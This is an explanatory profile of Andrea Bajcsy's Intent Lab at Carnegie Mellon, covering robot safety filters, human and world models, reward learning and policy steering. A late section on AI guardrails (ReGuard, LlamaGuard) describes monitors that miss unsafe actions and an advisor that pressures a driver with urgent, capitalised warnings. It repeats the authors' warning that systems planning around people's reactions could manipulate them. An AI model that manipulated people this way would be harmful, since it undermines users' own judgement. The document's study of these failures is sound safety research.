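# Andrea Bajcsy's Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon: its people and its research on trustworthy interactive robots

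## The lab, its people and its stated aims

The Interactive and Trustworthy Robotics Lab, or Intent Lab, is a research group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, led by Andrea Bajcsy, an assistant professor in the Robotics Institute. The group studies robots that learn from people or work near them. These robots use learned models of people and the physical world to help decide what to do. The models are sometimes wrong, and much of the lab's research is about how a robot can behave acceptably even when they are. This research combines machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of steering a physical system.

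Bajcsy earned a degree in computer science at the University of Maryland in 2016 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, according to her conference biography, ICLR's *Andrea Bajcsy* (2024). Her doctoral advisers were the roboticist Anca Dragan and the control theorist Claire Tomlin, and she spent the summer of 2021 as a research intern at the chip maker NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *Andrea Bajcsy*. The lab's roster lists no founding date, but 2023 is the most likely year. The earliest event on the roster is a holiday party that autumn, and the earliest CMU start date listed for a doctoral student is also 2023.

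### The basic concepts, in one kitchen

Suppose a robot arm stands at a kitchen table and someone asks it for an opened bag of sweets. Roboticists use the word "policy" for the rule that, many times during the task, turns readings from the arm's camera and other sensors into its next small motion. Today a policy is often a neural network, and often a pretrained robot policy, meaning that engineers trained it on many demonstrations before it was used in this kitchen. Vision-language-action models are pretrained policies that take camera images and a written instruction ("hand me the sweets") and produce motions.

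The person at the table is harder to model. A human model is the robot's mathematical estimate of how a person will act or what the person wants. It might predict that a hand will come in from the left within the next second, or that this person cares about keeping the bag upright and not about speed. A reward model is learned, and it scores how well a robot's behaviour matches what people want. A good one scores a recording of a gentle handover higher than one in which the gripper crushes the bag, and engineers can then use the scores to adjust the policy. This step is still necessary with more training data. Ran Tian, then one of Bajcsy's doctoral students, argued in a 2025 talk in the University of Maryland's *Future Leaders in Robotics and AI Seminar* that robots built on very large models do not automatically get better at doing what people prefer, and often get worse.

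A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action, such as what the camera will show if the gripper tilts the bag a little further. The model first encodes the camera images and other readings as a compact list of numbers, called the latent state, and then predicts how that list will change. By chaining these predictions, the robot may be able to predict that sweets will spill onto the table while they are still in the bag.

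The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as when the sweets are on the table. The unsafe set contains every state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. A bag that has tipped too far for the arm to right it in time is in the unsafe set, even if no sweets have fallen yet. A robot that reacts only to spilled sweets therefore reacts too late. To act in time, it needs to know where the unsafe set begins. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes that boundary and the actions that best keep the robot outside the set.

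An engineer can use the boundary to build a safety filter, a monitor that lets a policy act until its next action would be unsafe and then corrects or replaces that action. In the kitchen example, the filter would let the gripper close on the bag, but if the policy began to lift the bag by a bottom corner, the filter would substitute a motion that keeps the opening up. The policy doesn't have to account for spilling, and it could even be a person operating the robot by remote control.

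Engineers long computed such filters on quantities they could define by hand, such as positions and speeds. That works for collisions, but nobody has a simple formula for "about to spill". In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead computed a latent safety filter, which uses the latent states of a world model. They use the opened bag as their example.

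Every learned part of this kitchen robot is vulnerable to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. In an interview with the Robotics Institute's Mallory Lindahl (2025), Bajcsy gave the example of a robot that has trained only in light rooms and enters a dark one. She said many methods can detect that something is odd but don't give the robot a way to respond.

### The people

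In early 2026 the Intent Lab listed four doctoral students, three master's students and three undergraduates.

Kensuke Nakamura works on the theory and practice of safety filters. On the personal page *Kensuke Nakamura*, Nakamura describes the approach as combining optimal control (the branch of control theory that looks for the best action over time) with generative models. Nakamura came from Princeton, accepted CMU's offer in March 2023 and submitted a first paper from the lab a year later. By mid-2026, NVIDIA's *Kensuke Nakamura* also listed an internship with the company's autonomous-vehicle researchers. Junwon Seo works on the same filters, focusing on uncertainty. A filter can only be as reliable as its world model. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) start from the concern that an overconfident model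 will classify an unfamiliar danger as safe.

Yilin Wu studies robot arms that handle objects, and how to get pretrained policies to do what people intend. According to Wu's CV, Wu joined the lab in May 2024 after working at Stanford on robots that feed people, including one that places food in a person's mouth. Wu's later papers cover reward models that need little human feedback and "policy steering", in which the robot draws several candidate actions from its policy, predicts the outcome of each and carries out the most suitable one. Hyun Joe Jeong studies what a robot should do when it cannot safely carry out a request. In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong and Bajcsy, 2024), the robot checks before it moves whether its policy can reach the goal safely. If not, it proposes a different goal that the person can accept.

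Two doctoral students who left in 2025 connect the lab's older and newer work. Ran (Thomas) Tian, now a research scientist at NVIDIA, earned a Berkeley doctorate under Bajcsy and Masayoshi Tomizuka, a control engineer there, and moved from models of human behaviour to the alignment of pretrained policies. Ravi Pandya, now at the self-driving company Nuro, wrote the thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, which CMU Robotics Institute's *Pandya, Ravi* lists with several papers written with the CMU roboticist Changliu Liu. People react to robots, so a model of human behaviour that ignores the robot's influence will predict badly. For example, a robot that edges forward changes what the person in front of it does next.

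Several researchers from outside the lab often co-author its papers. Jaime Fisac, who runs the Princeton Safe Robotics Lab and advised Nakamura as an undergraduate, has written with Bajcsy since 2018. Lasse Peters of Delft University of Technology, a visiting student at the lab, has co-authored three papers, including the one on latent safety filters. Henny Admoni, who leads the Human And Robot Partners Lab at the CMU Robotics Institute, brings cognitive psychology to the work. Her papers with Bajcsy cover remote control of robot arms, learning from an expert who gives only occasional feedback, and policies in unfamiliar scenes.

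The lab's three robots are named after teas. Chai is a Franka, a robot arm common in research; Yorkshire is a Go1, a four-legged robot; and Ginger is a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm. The lab's research also covers drones and self-driving cars, though its roster includes neither.

### How the stated aims changed

In a profile for the CMU Robotics Institute that was online by May 2024, Bajcsy said her goal was robots that "interact safely despite imperfect human models". Her examples were a car that slows down around an erratic pedestrian and an assistive robot that learns only from feedback it can interpret. The lab's page at the Institute, from about the same time, adds two examples of robots that failed because they relied on a human model that did not fit the person. In one, a drone flies head-on into a pedestrian whose movements its model could not predict. In the other, a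 person corrects a robot arm by hand because it is carrying a coffee mug too far above the table. The robot wrongly infers that the person wants the mug at an angle, and the coffee spills.

By November 2025 the Intent Lab was describing its subject as how robots "powered by AI" can interact safely and intelligently with humans. The description no longer mentioned the imperfect human model, but it still centred on people, and the lab still promised experiments with real participants.

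The group's talks had already gone beyond its home page, to hazards that don't depend on predicting where a person will walk. In a March 2025 talk, CMU Robotics Institute's *Robot Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance*, Nakamura gave the examples of coffee that overflows because a robot pours too fast and dishes that fall because it pulls a mug too quickly from a cupboard. In a talk that August, CMU Robotics Institute's *Towards Open World Robot Safety*, Bajcsy added areas behind caution tape and requests that the robot is not confident it can carry out.

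Bajcsy's 2026 profile at the CMU Robotics Institute reflects the aims she had already described in her talks. Her stated goal is now "embodied AI agents", AI systems with a body, that interact reliably with the "open world", by which she means complex real settings such as homes and streets. She wants to measure a robot's confidence in its task and its models, to prevent hazards like "tearing, spilling, or breaking", and to align AI models with what users value but find hard to specify. Her list of methods no longer includes Bayesian inference, a standard way to update a guess about a person as evidence comes in, but adds reinforcement learning and uncertainty quantification.

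The newest statement of aims came on 15 October 2026, when the university announced that Bajcsy had won a Packard Fellowship. Kohlhaas (2026), in *Bajcsy Awarded Packard Fellowship for Science and Engineering*, reports a "central hypothesis" behind her research: a robot can show nuanced safety behaviour only if its representation of the world is equally nuanced. It is hard to dispute that representation matters, since no filter computed on a robot's internal state can tell a full cup from an empty one if that state consists of positions and speeds. The claim that a nuanced representation is necessary is more ambitious. A crude rule such as "keep every cup upright and move slowly" also prevents most spills without a rich representation, so the hypothesis amounts to a prediction that such rules will stop being adequate as robots take on more varied work. A workshop that Nakamura and Bajcsy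 organised with five colleagues in July 2026, *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots* (2026), gave a good example in support of this prediction: a robot must not break an egg while shopping for groceries, but it has to break one to make an omelette.

The biggest change between 2024 and 2026 is in which model the lab distrusts. At first it was the robot's model of the person, but now it is just as often the model of the physical world or the pretrained policy itself. The lab's approach to hazards also changed. In 2024 spilled coffee was evidence that a robot had misread a person, and by 2025 the research problem was how to prevent the spill. The role of people has changed somewhat too. They used to be mainly pedestrians to predict and teachers to interpret, but the Packard announcement also describes them as engineers, policymakers and everyday users who should have a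 say in how the robot behaves.

The group's basic approach is much the same as before. A robot acts on a learned model, the system checks whether the model can be trusted at that moment, and if it can't, the robot takes a cautious action derived from control theory. Bajcsy's abstract for an August 2026 talk, in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2026), describes the group's work as uniting modern machine learning with classical formulations of safety from control theory, in nearly the same words as a year earlier.

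### Grants and published work

The grant that fits this agenda most closely is a five-year CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), its main programme for early-career faculty. Lindahl (2025) announced it that May under the project title "Formalizing Open World Safety for Interactive Robots". The grants website FindGrants reproduces the abstract and lists a ceiling of $650,000 and an end date of February 2030. The abstract is more specific than any of the mission statements and contains three aims. Robots should assess for themselves how far to trust their learned models of human behaviour. They should update their idea of what is unsafe when a person tells them something, for instance in plain language. Their safety policies should also extend to uncertainty and latent states. The first aim is almost the same as the 2024 mission. The award also pays for teaching, including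 a "red-teaming challenge" in which college students design robot safety algorithms and then try to break them.

Bajcsy also received a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in September 2025 for a project that combines research on uncertainty and safety, including what a robot should do once it detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds Bajcsy and a co-investigator, Dr. Raghunathan, to evaluate the safety of AI systems with adversarial multi-player games, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Andrea Bajcsy*. That grant extends beyond robots, and the programme behind it began in February 2025 as AI Safety Science, with a focus on large language models, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).

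The Packard Fellowship is worth $985,834 over five years, more than the NSF award, and the foundation chose 20 fellows for 2026. The money is unrestricted, so Bajcsy is free to change research direction again.

The Intent Lab's publication list, which runs to June 2026, helps show how far its research followed its stated aims. The lab continued to study human interaction after the talks turned to spills and caution tape. Its 2025 publications include a paper by Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy on robots that learn to influence people safely, another on robots that influence people over long periods, and a third on learning how people and animals behave from casual home videos. By contrast, none of the six entries dated 2026 mentions predicting human behaviour in its title, and most concern world models, safety filters or steering pretrained policies. Half a year of titles is thin evidence for a trend,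 though, and one of the six is about reward models, which are still an attempt to work out what people want.

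## 2017 to 2024: learning from people whom the robot cannot fully predict

The lab's oldest ideas about people come from Bajcsy's work at Berkeley, before the lab existed. In 2017 she was studying how a robot arm should respond when someone pushes it. Suppose the arm is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table, and a person presses the arm down. Most controllers at the time treated the push as a disturbance. The arm gave way, then returned to its planned path when the person let go, so the person had to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, and that the robot should use the push to work out what they want.

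### Learning from a push

Their method gives every path a cost, and the robot looks for the path with the lowest one. The cost is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the path such as the mug's height or its distance from a laptop. Engineers choose the features in advance, and the robot learns the weights. When someone pushes the arm, the algorithm bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, which gives an estimate of the path the person had in mind. It then adjusts each weight:

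new weight = old weight − step size × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

For example, if the height feature is 1.0 on the planned path and 0.4 on the corrected one, the difference is −0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the cost weight on height rises by 0.3. This penalizes high paths more, so the robot replans and carries the mug lower for the rest of the task. Earlier methods for learning from corrections were mostly designed to improve the next attempt, whereas this one changes the current attempt.

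Ideally the robot would track every set of weights the person might have in mind, and sometimes move in ways that help tell them apart. That takes too long to compute while the arm is moving, so the algorithm uses the rule as a shortcut and keeps only its single best estimate.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. They had to make a robot arm keep a cup upright, keep it close to the table, or keep it away from a laptop. Everyone tried each task twice with the learning method and twice with a controller that yielded to pushes and then returned to its plan. With learning, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three measures). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 with learning and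 1.7 without. They didn't find the learning robot easier to anticipate, though, and one said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The robot's job in the study was easier than it would be in a real kitchen in two ways. The researchers set the goal of each task and showed it to participants beforehand, so the robot never had to discover a private preference. They also gave the robot only two features per task, its speed and the feature that needed correcting.

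### Confidence in the human model

If the relevant feature is missing, the same rule can make the robot perform worse. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height, and the person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright. The push will probably also move the arm up or down a little, and the algorithm will treat that as a preference about height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this made the arm's path oscillate. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem by itself, because all the explanations the robot is comparing are wrong.

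Their remedy uses a common model of human choice called "noisily rational". It assumes that people tend to choose low-cost actions but don't always manage to:

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C(u; θ)) / Σ exp(−β C(u′; θ))

Here u is the person's action, θ is the set of weights, and C is the cost of the action under those weights. The sum covers every action u′ the person could have taken. The parameter β sets how strongly the robot expects people to prefer lower-cost actions. If there are two possible actions, with costs of 1 and 2, the lower-cost action has a probability of 0.5 when β is 0, about 0.73 when β is 1, and more than 0.99 when β is 5.

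Engineers usually fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from what the person does and use it as a measure of confidence in the human model. For a push, the algorithm computes the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down, so the actual push is close to the smallest one and β is high. Someone who wants the cup upright will push in directions that barely change its height, so β is low. The algorithm converts β into a probability that the robot's features can explain the push, using practice data in which the researchers knew whether they could. It then multiplies the update by that probability. At a probability of 0.1, the weight in the mug example would rise by about 0.03 instead of 0.3.

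This prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it still can't learn the right one, because it has no feature for the cup's angle. Bobu and colleagues also point out that the more a robot's model can express, the more likely it is that some wrong explanation will fit a push fairly well and the robot will treat the mismatch as noise. Only a lot of varied feedback would reveal the mistake. This limitation is likely to matter more for the lab's later reward models, which learn from video rather than from a short list of features.

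Low confidence can also make a robot more careful around people who never touch it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues had already used β this way in 2018 in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot modelled a pedestrian as someone walking towards one of several known goals. When the person's steps fit none of the goals, β fell and the formula spread its probability over more possible movements. To avoid all the likely positions, the robot then had to leave the person more room.

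### Deception Game

A robot usually learns more about a person by watching them for another second, but most safety methods ignored this. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) included this learning in the safety calculation. The paper came from Fisac's group at Princeton, with Nakamura and Bajcsy at CMU as co-authors. In its main example, a car approaches a person who is crossing the road either on foot or on a much faster Segway. The calculation tracks the positions of both the car and the person, along with the car's changing estimate of whether the person is walking or riding. It prepares for the worst the person could do, but excludes either possibility if its estimated probability falls below a threshold, until new evidence raises it again.

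In 1,000 simulated trials of a simplified version, this policy never failed and took 4.73 seconds on average. A policy that always guarded against both types also never failed, but averaged 6.27 seconds. A policy that planned only for the more likely type averaged 4.49 seconds but failed in 11% of trials.

### Which prediction errors matter

However good the predictions, some will be wrong, and not all of the errors matter. If a self-driving car wrongly expects a parked car far down the street to pull out, it may still drive exactly as it should. If it wrongly expects a stopped truck ahead to move off, it may crash. The usual measure of accuracy is the average distance between predicted and actual positions, which can be the same in both cases. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, proposed measuring the effect on the robot's decision instead, using regret:

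regret = reward of the best action in hindsight − reward of the action taken

Both rewards depend on what the other people actually did. If the robot took the best available action, its regret is zero, no matter how bad the prediction was.

Rewards aren't always comparable between scenes. In one simulated scene, the car predicted that a stopped truck would accelerate, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at an intersection. The collision's regret was 11.4 and the swerve's was 11.7, so the collision looked slightly less serious. Nakamura and colleagues therefore replaced rewards with probabilities. They used a version of the noisily rational formula to assign a probability to each of the robot's own options, then subtracted the probability of the action taken from that of the best one. This "generalized regret" was 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for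 the swerve.

The new score measures something slightly different. The formula gives almost no probability to an action that trails the best one by 11 points, so in both scenes the score is roughly the probability of the best action. The score is high when one action was clearly better than the rest and lower when several were about equally good. This is a reasonable way to find avoidable mistakes, but the result depends on which alternatives the planner considers. A clearer advantage is that the score also works for planners that generate motions directly and have no reward function.

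The researchers ran a driving system through 96 simulated traffic scenes, each 20 seconds long, and picked out the 20 worst by each measure. Only 35% of the scenes with the largest prediction errors were also among the 20 worst by regret. In one of the high-error scenes, most of the error came from a distant vehicle that the system kept predicting would change lanes. The original and generalized versions of regret matched on 95% of scenes, so the switch to probabilities made little difference here.

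They also tried generalized regret on a small wheeled robot whose planner had no reward function. In single illustrative runs, the regret was 0.307 when a wrong prediction led the robot into a person's path and 0.053 when a wrong prediction did no harm.

The most useful experiment tested whether regret could identify good training data. The researchers set aside 20 scenes for testing and retrained the prediction model on different selections from the other 76. Only three of the test scenes had high regret. The results for those three, averaged over three training runs, were:

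| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.49 | 0.019 |
| 20 at random | 7.21 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.76 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.18 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the 20 high-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65%, about twice the reduction from 20 random scenes. Ordinary accuracy figures would not have shown most of this benefit, because the average prediction error in the same test scenes was only about 9% lower in the best high-regret run than in the best random run.

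The paper describes the high-regret selection as competitive with the full data. That is generous for collisions, since training on all 76 scenes gave a collision cost less than a third of the selection's. The test also used only three scenes. And because this version of regret can be calculated only after people have acted, engineers can use it to choose which recordings to learn from, but a robot can't use it as a warning during an encounter.

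### A general view of AI safety

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac extended this way of thinking from robots to AI systems in general. The paper is the clearest public statement of Bajcsy's views on AI safety. They distinguish between values and needs. Values are things people want more of, and belong in the objective that an AI system optimises. Needs are requirements whose violation could cause unacceptable and often irreparable damage, such as serious injury or financial ruin. They belong in hard constraints, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh. Bajcsy and Fisac call an interaction safe if it meets the person's critical needs at all times.

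So nobody can judge an AI system's output in isolation, because the harm may depend on how the person responds. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. A filter that checks sentences one at a time would let this through, because the sentence is harmless in itself. But the child might choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A system that considered the next few steps would specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

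Bajcsy and Fisac describe this feedback loop as a game. The AI system chooses outputs that keep the interaction as far from failure as possible, while an imaginary adversary chooses the human responses that bring it closest. This is reachability analysis applied to a conversation. A safety filter would intervene when the chatbot's next output would let the adversary force a failure. They prove that a conversation that starts safe stays safe if the monitor's predictions are accurate and the person behaves within the assumed limits. "Safe" here means safe by the AI system's own assessment, so the theorem doesn't cover harms the system doesn't detect.

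Those limits matter a lot. Bajcsy and Fisac write that an AI system should be able to maintain safety for "any conceivable human behavior". Their own example doesn't meet this standard if the standard is taken literally. A child could conceivably hear "microwave-safe" and still use a metal bowl, and the AI system couldn't prevent this by refusing to answer.

They recognise that worst-case assumptions have often made automated systems too cautious, even in ordinary situations. They also say that an AI system that always followed its safety policy would probably be useless to its users. The filter partly addresses this by intervening only at the last possible moment, but if the person might do anything, that moment comes very early. They therefore also let designers assume narrower limits on what the person might do, for instance that people won't knowingly do something harmful. This makes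 the approach more practical, but the guarantee then covers only the behaviour that the designers allowed for.

*Deception Game* tested this choice in a harder version of the road-crossing problem, where the person could also be heading for any of nine destinations. The cautious policy, which guarded against every possibility, failed to complete between 54.5% and 84.6% of trials, depending on how the simulated person behaved, mostly because it ran out of time. The policy with narrower limits failed to complete 5.9% of trials against an adversary that stayed within them. But when the adversary ignored the limits, the narrower policy had safety failures in 36.4% of trials, compared with 8.1% for the cautious one.

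Real pedestrians rarely try to cause a collision. The narrower policy was safer with simulated people who walked somewhat erratically towards a destination, failing in 0.5% of trials compared with 5.2% for the other policy. Hu and colleagues had to approximate both policies with reinforcement learning, so neither had a safety guarantee. These results favour planning for a realistic range of human behaviour over trying to handle any conceivable behaviour, as long as designers state the limits of that range openly and check them against what people do.

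### From refusal to recovery

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), Pandya, Bland and colleagues turned the proposal into working software for agents that run on large language models. Bajcsy and Fisac jointly supervised the work. Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as harmful. This is sensible when a user asks for bomb-making instructions, but if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act can cause a crash.

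Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with about one billion parameters. From a text description of the situation, it estimates how close the agent would come to failure if it took each possible action and then acted as safely as it could. ReGuard learns these estimates through reinforcement learning in a simulator. When the estimate for the agent's chosen action is negative, ReGuard substitutes a safer one, much as the lab's latent safety filters do for robots.

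The main test was a simulated car that moved at constant speed past two obstacles, while a language model chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller that had exact information about the car's position. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5% of runs and GPT-4o in 31.7%. Neither was trained for the task, and both are now old, so their results are weak evidence about the best current models. A small model trained on another language model's judgments of single actions succeeded in 44.4%.

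ReGuard worked less well as a monitor. It correctly approved 99% of safe actions but caught only 56% of unsafe ones, and missing an unsafe action is more dangerous than rejecting a safe one. It missed them because it overestimated how well it could recover afterwards.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other language models as they drove, and compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail they had retrained for the task. ReGuard produced the most safe arrivals with all three models. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it refused an action, and a real moving car can't stop instantly. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard helped little, because LlamaGuard had learned to detect actions that would cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to steer away.

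In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total below 50 dollars by removing no more than five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. Three smaller models succeeded with four or five, though eight carts are too few to rank the models reliably.

Another driving test was closer to the situation in the 2024 paper, because the AI system could only advise a driver, played by a second language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard stepped in at risky moments, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. They rose from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver instructed to do the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent. ReGuard stressed the danger to this driver and put the recommended action in capital letters. That was useful here, but Bajcsy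 and Fisac had warned that systems able to plan around people's reactions could also manipulate them.

None of these tests included the worst-case human from the 2024 paper. ReGuard learned to advise a particular simulated driver, and its safety calculation did not assume that the driver would respond in the worst possible way. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety, although they suggest that statistical guarantees could be added after training. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably detects harm, which is simple when harm depends on the total in a shopping cart but much harder when a child is using a microwave.

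## 2023 to 2026: fitting pretrained robot policies to what people want

In the pushing experiments, engineers gave the robot a short list of features, and it learned how much a person cared about each one. A pretrained policy has no such list. It imitates demonstrations, so if the demonstrators did a task in several ways, it learns several ways, including some that its user won't accept. In one of the lab's test cases, a robot arm picks up a bag of crisps. Half of the demonstrations grasp the bag by its top edge, and half squeeze the middle, which can crush the crisps. The policy learns both, but the demonstrations don't show which one a particular person prefers.

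Chatbot developers usually deal with this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. For robots, the comparisons are slow to collect because a machine has to carry out each behaviour before anyone can judge it. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task.

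### Learning which parts of a video matter

A reward model that scores videos has to learn which details matter and how good or bad they are. RLHF learns both from the same comparisons, so with few comparisons it may base its scores on something irrelevant, such as the background. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argued that learned representations often miss what people care about, and that researchers should work on this directly. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did so with Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which uses the comparisons only to adjust the representation and then computes the reward with a fixed formula.

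The representation comes from an encoder, a neural network that turns each video frame into a list of numbers. Tian and colleagues took an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs and retrained its last layer. A person ranks three videos of the task, and the encoder should then place the second-best video closer to the best one than the worst video is:

P(ranking) = exp(−d(best, second)) / [exp(−d(best, second)) + exp(−d(best, worst))]

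Here d is the distance between the encoder's representations of two videos. If the two distances are 1 and 3, the person's ranking has a probability of 0.88. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. Training adjusts the encoder to make the rankings people gave as probable as possible. Ideally, the encoder ends up placing videos close together if they differ only in the colour of the table, and far apart if they differ in how the gripper holds the bag.

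To measure the distance, RAPL uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It matches the frames of one video to similar frames in the other, giving every frame equal weight, and adds up the remaining mismatch. The same matching supplies the reward for each frame of the robot's new behaviour:

reward = −Σ (mismatch with a preferred frame × share of the match assigned to it)

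The sum covers every frame of a video the person likes, so the robot gets the highest reward when its behaviour resembles that video in the ways that matter to the person.

Tian and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a simulated person whose true preferences they knew. A robot arm had to push two objects to a goal area, preferably together. With 150 rankings, the policy trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward. Ordinary RLHF with the same rankings succeeded at most about 10% of the time, and doubling its data helped only slightly. RAPL still reached about 45% with 25 rankings. In a simpler simulated world, RLHF came much closer to RAPL, so RAPL's advantage seems to depend on how complicated the scene is.

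The comparison also slightly favoured RAPL, because its formula used ten expert demonstration videos that RLHF did not. But the videos can't explain the whole difference, because several other encoders used the same matching formula without learning from the person's rankings, and they failed too.

The 2024 follow-up used a real robot arm for three tasks: picking up a cup by its handle, picking up the bag of crisps by its edge, and placing a fork in a bowl without touching its tines or dropping it from too high. Crushable bags are hard to simulate, so the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which needs no simulator. For each pair of motion plans, it makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred one relative to the other. This takes many pairs, so the researchers used RAPL to learn a reward from one person's 20 rankings, then used that reward to generate 200 more automatically.

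Averaged over the three tasks, the share of acceptable behaviour rose from 27% to 67%. Using 100 handmade rankings also gave 67%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that RAPL needs a fifth as much human data. An RLHF reward trained on the same 20 rankings didn't improve the average, and one trained on 60 reached 50%. RAPL did worst on the fork, at 50% compared with 70% for the handmade rankings. Each score comes from 15 trials per task, so a ten-point gap on one task is only one or two trials. Tian and colleagues didn't test whether fewer than 100 handmade rankings would be enough, so the saving could be smaller.

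### Choosing a plan before the robot moves

Retraining the policy fixes one preference in place, but preferences can depend on the situation. The handle is the best place to hold a cup until someone gets oil on it. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, used policy steering instead, so the policy itself stayed the same. Their method, FOREWARN, has four steps:

1. The policy generates 100 candidate motion plans, and the software combines them into six.
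2. A world model predicts the latent states that would follow each of the six.
3. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, describes each predicted outcome in words, for example that the robot grasps the cup by its handle.
4. The same model reads the six descriptions and the person's instruction, and picks a plan.

The third step needed special training because vision-language models learn from images, not latent states. The researchers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on descriptions they had written by hand, giving it the world model's latent states in place of images. It then described 87% of outcomes correctly for the cup and 75% for the bag. A version that worked directly from the planned actions, with no world model, got 37% and 36%. GPT-4o, which had no special training, got 61% and 43% even when it saw real images of the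 outcomes.

The researchers then measured how often the robot completed each task the way the person wanted. They ran 20 trials per task, first with the instructions used in training and then with new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
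| FOREWARN | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Without the world model | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Without the descriptions | 80 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Success-or-failure classifier | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The new instructions largely reversed what counted as good. The cup now had an oily handle, the bag had to be as secure as possible, and the fork needed the firmest grip, which meant holding the tines. The classifier matched FOREWARN on the original instructions but did far worse on the new ones. That isn't surprising, since it never received the instruction and had learned that handles were good. A more useful comparison is the version without descriptions, in which a vision-language model chose directly from the latent states. It also did badly with new instructions. Describing the outcomes in words seems to let the model apply its general knowledge about things like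 oily handles.

FOREWARN can help only if the policy already produces a suitable plan. The policy usually did in these tests, because the researchers had trained it on equal numbers of each kind of grasp. FOREWARN can't detect when all six plans are bad. It also takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan, which is fast enough for picking up a cup from a table but too slow for catching a moving one. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the world model's imprecise predictions. But when they gave the language model the actual outcome instead of a prediction, its descriptions became only five points more accurate for the cup and two for the bag, so better predictions alone may not help much on these two tasks.

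### Checking actions against the robot's written plan

Some newer vision-language-action models write a short plan before they move. This should help with long tasks, but the motions don't always follow the plan. In one example, the model writes that it will pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that on one set of familiar tasks the written plans were always right, and most failures came from the motions.

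Their remedy, SEAL, checks each step of the plan separately. After the model writes the next step, it generates ten possible action sequences, and a simulator plays out each one. GPT-4o then judges from images of the result whether the sequence achieved the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Wu and colleagues tested SEAL on simulated household tasks, with 50 trials per task. The table shows percentage success rates after training on the largest dataset. All the methods build on π0, a published vision-language-action model.

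| Test | No written plan | No written plan, learned scoring of actions | Written plan, unchecked | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Rephrased instructions | 73 | 71 | 86 | 95 |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 16 | 16 | 38 | 53 |
| New camera angle and background | 28 | 23 | 25 | 45 |

On new combinations, writing a plan helped more than checking it. Checking also needs a capable policy. With the smallest training set, SEAL succeeded on 16% of new combinations and the unchecked policy on 18%, presumably because few of the ten candidates were good.

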